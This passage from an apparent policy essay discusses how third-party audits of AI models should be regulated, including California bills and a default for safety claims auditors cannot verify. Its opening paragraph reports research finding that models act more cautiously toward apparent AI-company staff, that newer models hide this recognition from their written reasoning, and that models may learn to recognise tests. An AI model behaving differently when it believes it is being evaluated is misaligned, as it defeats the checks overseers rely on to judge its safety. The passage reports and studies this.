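The strongest argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows how to do some of these tests well. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models changed their behaviour depending on who they thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. Embedded evaluators who use employee accounts might therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this. A statute that prescribed today's tests could force regulators to keep relying on them after models had learned to recognise those tests.

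Legal duties can also produce shallow audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. In the group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), he and his colleagues cite a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

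Others think voluntary audits are the greater risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries that companies will test their models mainly for show and argues that strong legal requirements can prevent this. She has also heard evaluators share METR's concern about staying on good terms with the companies.

Wiblin adds that rules are urgent. He thinks AI might begin to do essentially all the work of designing its successors as early as summer 2027, so rules would need to be in place within three to nine months. That forecast is very uncertain, and a rushed rule could be a bad one. But even if he is wrong by several years, developers are releasing models now, and regulators already have to treat the unverified safety evidence for them in some way.

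Much of the case for flexibility concerns test methods, which a default doesn't have to prescribe. A law could require assessors to identify claims they couldn't verify and specify the consequence, while leaving them free to choose and replace their tests. If a new method made a claim verifiable, the default would stop applying to it. The objections do apply to the choice of consequence. If legislators chose outright rejection for every unverifiable claim, they could block safe systems, and the rule would be hard to reverse once companies and auditors had adapted to it.

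California could try a limited version without passing another law. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for independent verification organisations by May 2027, and SB 813 requires it to align them with existing professional audit standards where practicable. Financial auditors already have to limit or disclaim their opinion when they can't get enough evidence. The agency could ask AI verifiers to do the same, and to record whether the company had refused access or the evidence didn't exist. Under the present law, this would affect only developers that chose to hire such a verifier, but it would give legislators some experience of the rule before they decided whether to make verification compulsory.
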